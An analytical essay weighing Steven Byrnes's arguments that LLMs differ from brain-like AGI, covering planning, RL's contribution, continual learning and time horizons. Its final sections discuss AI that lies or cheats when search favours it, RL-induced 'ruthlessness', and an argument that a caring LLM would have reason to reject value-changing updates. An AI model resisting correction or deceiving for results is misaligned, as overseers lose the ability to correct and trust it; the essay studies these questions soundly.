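LLMs that reason in writing make plans one thought at a time, much as Byrnes thinks the brain does. They write down an approach, follow it for a while, write that it isn't working and try another. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Byrnes explains how training produces this. He says the model tries many things, and reward strengthens whatever led to the right answer, including noticing mistakes and trying one strategy after another.

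MuZero uses separate networks and a search program to propose actions, predict their results, judge them and choose one. An LLM can do all of this with one network, in a single sentence such as "deleting this file would break the login page, so I'll rename it instead". However, no separate program makes sure that the LLM considers the main alternatives, as tree search does in MuZero, and the reason the LLM gives for its choice may not be the real one.

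This difference may not matter much for the misalignment argument. Byrnes's cancer example requires no more foresight than an agent has when it wants to finish its task and writes out what would happen if its programmer opened her laptop.

Some planning also happens inside the network before any of it appears in writing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal calculations using features that are easier for people to interpret, such as one for the idea of a rabbit. After a first line ending in "grab it", the "rabbit" feature was active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a second line ending in "habit" instead.

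This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation would be, because it changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme. But the plan covered only one line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only part of what the model was doing.

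Researchers have also found something like a critic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning tasks in text form, including a version of Daw and colleagues' two-stage game. They broke the model's internal activity into simpler components and found some that closely tracked value estimates and TD errors. Interfering with these components made the model worse at the tasks.

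Llama was trained to predict text, not to calculate TD errors, so the result supports the suggestion from the 2021 discussion of Byrnes's essay that a good enough predictor might develop a critic's function by itself. The tasks were tiny, though, with every reward stated explicitly. Nobody has shown that an LLM uses signals like these to decide whether a half-written program or a research plan is promising.

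### How much reinforcement learning contributes

Byrnes argues that LLMs get nearly all of their ability from imitating people. If they got most of it from reward instead, they would be closer to the assumed architecture than they look. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he cites Karan and Du, Venhoff and colleagues, and Yue and colleagues, who play down what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds.

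He gives Shapira two reasons. One is that reward carries little information. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and then learns only whether its answer was right, it receives at most one bit. In pretraining, it receives a correction at every token, so 10,000 tokens would supply 10,000 bits even at one bit each. He therefore thinks one can't judge the importance of reinforcement learning by how much computing power developers use for it.

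His other reason is that, according to one of the papers, a model without RLVR can also usually find the right answer in a thousand attempts. Picking the best of a thousand attempts takes about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Finding the answer with a randomly initialised network would take hundreds or thousands of bits, so nearly all the improvement must have come before the reinforcement learning.

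This is a reasonable way to measure where the knowledge came from, but it understates how much reward can help with a long task. Suppose a project has 100 steps that must all succeed, and training raises the success rate per step from 90% to 99%. The chance of finishing rises from about 1 in 38,000 to 37%, a gain of nearly 14 bits. Someone who needs the project done can't run it thousands of times and keep the attempt that worked. A change that adds no new knowledge can therefore turn a model that almost never finishes a project into one that often does.

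Byrnes also acknowledges that he doesn't work at an AI company and isn't sure how far to trust studies by people who don't know the companies' latest methods. A commenter on his essay objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so papers from 2025 may not stay relevant for long. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone, without examples of good reasoning, raised its model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

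The rewards in RLVR are programmed, as Byrnes assumes, but developers write a separate check for each kind of task instead of one function for everything the agent does. Patel thinks this is a sign that something is missing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. People don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

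### Context and notes in place of new parameters

Demski objected in 2021 that broad training before release could make continual learning unnecessary. This could happen because, as gwern argues in *Scaling hypothesis*, internet text poses so many different problems that a model has to learn how to learn in order to predict it, even though nobody designed GPT to do that.

Demski's view has held up very well as a forecast of what developers would do. An LLM can learn the conventions of a company's code from its context and then follow them, and agents save notes to files that they reread later. These methods are enough to handle Byrnes's example of an idea learned in conversation. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with a second, which includes OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but how a system handles its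 context can evidently make a large difference without any change to its parameters.

Byrnes makes a more precise objection in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He asks readers to imagine an LLM whose training data contains nothing about linear algebra. Someone then puts several linear algebra textbooks into its context and asks it to solve hard problems that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the LLM would fail, no matter how much it wrote.

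An LLM processes its context through a fixed series of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of the layers before it. Ideas in a textbook also build on each other. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If a textbook in the context contains a longer chain of new ideas than the model can work through in one pass, the model can't write a useful next token. The next pass uses the same parameters, so it has the same problem. Writing notes doesn't help, because they are just more text that the model would have to understand in the same way. A human student would study the books for weeks, and her brain would gradually change until sentences that had been gibberish made sense.

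A commenter replied that writing removes the limit on sequential steps. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can go through a million layers in sequence, as long as it passes its intermediate conclusions along in the text. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits, but a page of explanation can carry much more. The commenter suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that it needed fewer layers to understand each new idea. Byrnes doubts that any explanation could be good enough.

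Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so both predictions are still open. Byrnes's argument is more persuasive for a new science than for an ordinary job, where most of the concepts are in the training data. The commenter made a related point about AI research, which might need few deep new concepts because the existing ones are well developed. If so, LLMs could automate the invention of their successors without passing Byrnes's test.

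Another commenter offered a possible counterexample, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which a network learns to imitate another agent's whole learning history. If the network had picked up the learning process itself, it should keep improving beyond the point where its teacher stopped. Byrnes proposed ending the recordings while the teacher was still improving and checking whether the imitator overtook it. The commenter eventually agreed that the graph they were discussing didn't show this, though he thought the paper's results on new tasks might still be some evidence.

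### Models whose parameters do change

Developers are also working on ways to update parameters during use. Commenters on Byrnes's post pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana released in February 2026. A second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of parameter changes, so the LLM can use the information without keeping the document in its context. The changes take the form:

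new W = W + BA

W is one of the model's large tables of parameters, and B and A are two thin tables that form the adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, B and A together contain about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. One commenter thought adapters of today's size were too small to hold a new field of knowledge but much larger ones might work. Byrnes doesn't count Doc-to-LoRA as real continual learning.

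At least one product has gone further. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the software company Cursor describes a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. The company releases a new version, collects data on which suggestions people accept, and uses the data to train the next version, in a cycle of about two hours. In an example of how such a reward could work, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

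0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the probability that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor reports that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that people accepted them 28% more often.

This comes close to combining a programmed reward with continual learning in a commercial product. But the model performs a very narrow task, all users share it, and nobody expects it to build on a new concept over several months. The example shows that frequent updates can be practical when the reward arrives within seconds and millions of people supply it.

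A series of models can also learn if developers train each one partly on its predecessors' experience. Byrnes doubts that this could go on indefinitely without outside help. In the comments on his February essay, he argues that the choice of which new ideas to keep has to depend on what works, because a model that keeps whatever seems right to it will accumulate mistakes and get worse.

Developers already have such a selection method where an automatic check exists, as in formal mathematics, and AlphaProof improved in this way. It is less clear what would play this role in politics, management or a new science. In The Decoder's report on his criticism of the industry, Sutton stresses an older technical problem, which is that networks tend to overwrite what they have learned when they are trained on something new.

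### Long projects

In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (2025), Shapira summarised Byrnes's view as a belief that LLMs would plateau before they became truly dangerous. Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau" in early 2026. He told Shapira that chess programs haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess, and that he should have said LLMs will never match people in some abilities. He also said he supposed he would have been surprised by how much LLMs could do.

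His standard for AGI is high. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he gives the example of writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help. He says today's LLMs fall "wildly, comically short" of this. He makes the same point with smaller examples. Someone who packs groceries every day develops a feel for what goes where. He thinks that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would be better at using it than an LLM.

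METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4, from 2023, a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

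Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the horizon has been doubling about every four months. Going from 16 hours to a working year of roughly 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. If the trend continued, LLM agents would complete year-long tasks half the time by about the second half of 2028.

Byrnes would reject the extrapolation, because he thinks a year of work requires building new concepts on top of one another in a way that two days of work doesn't. Existing measurements can't settle this, because METR's tasks are mostly separate pieces of technical work, and doing some of them doesn't help an agent with the others. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at Berkeley who designs tests of continual learning, complains in a talk that people discuss how smart agents are but not how much they learn.

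In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Even among the system's successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours, more than half needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

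This is evidence against the view that LLMs can do only what takes a person a few minutes. Byrnes told Shapira that they are much better at imitating what people do over minutes, or maybe hours, than over days, weeks or months. There is already some evidence against the boundary he describes. His claim about running long projects unaided has held so far, but mainly because "unaided" is a demanding condition.

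### Whether good behaviour will carry over

Using coding agents made Shapira somewhat more sympathetic to optimists. The agents did a lot of work, then stopped and waited for instructions, without any sign of wanting more. Byrnes thinks this is almost no evidence about the agents he is worried about.

His February essay starts from the observation that if an AI does something impressive, something must explain how it found the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who know what to do, or it searches for actions that achieve its objective, which he calls consequentialism. An AI that imitates mostly decent people will mostly act decently, but one that searches will lie or cheat if that works better, unless its developers find a way to prevent this.

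Byrnes expects ruthlessness by default whether or not LLMs get far beyond human knowledge. If they continue to rely on imitation, he argues, they won't get that far, and someone will eventually build a different kind of AI that can. If developers do find a way to take LLMs that far, they will have to use consequentialism.

To explain why imitation isn't enough, he imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. People in a similar position invented language, science and industry without anyone giving them new training data. He thinks today's LLMs couldn't do this. If someone modified them so that they could, they would have to keep selecting new ideas by their results, and over the centuries this would dilute whatever kindness they had learned from human text.

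If AGI comes from a new kind of system, Byrnes is probably right that we can't infer its motives from Claude's behavior. His argument is less convincing if developers build AGI by extending LLMs. A commenter suggested that an LLM might become a consequentialist with fairly human goals because it started by imitating people. People choose actions for their results, and most are not ruthless. Byrnes answers that people have innate social drives that last throughout their lives, whereas an LLM would have only its initial training, which later updates could erase. But Byrnes's own account of goal-directed agents implies that an LLM that cares about people would have some reason to reject updates that would make it stop caring.

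Byrnes says in the interview that RLVR adds a little ruthlessness, especially in early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, and that companies have since learned to limit the damage. This suggests a way to test his view before anyone builds a superintelligence. If he is right, models should become harder to keep honest as reward accounts for more of their ability, and developers' remedies should reduce that ability somewhat. His view would lose support if developers greatly increased the role of reward, with tasks lasting weeks and few human examples to copy, and the models stayed as honest as before.

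### Results that would count against each side

Byrnes's claim about ability would be wrong if an LLM agent with fixed parameters ran a growing company for years, or developed a new branch of mathematics from its own notes and then built further on it. The linear algebra experiment would be easier to run, and researchers could make it easier still by inventing a small field whose concepts build on one another in a similar way. A clear success would remove his main reason for thinking that parameters have to change.

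The case for LLMs would weaken if they kept improving at separate tasks but stopped improving at jobs that depend on what the agent learned last month, or if developers still had to build practice environments for each new kind of work several years from now. Patel's dilemma would then look correct, and Demski's expectation that broad training could replace learning on the job would look too optimistic. Sutton's view that human knowledge is the wrong place to start would gain most from an agent that began with no human text and overtook LLMs at something people pay for.

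Byrnes's predictions would be hardest to judge if an LLM reached AGI only after developers let its parameters keep changing throughout its use. He would have been right about continual learning but wrong to expect a different paradigm. The LLM would match the assumed architecture to the extent that a critic and a planner had developed inside the network, and interpretability researchers might not be able to tell how far they had.
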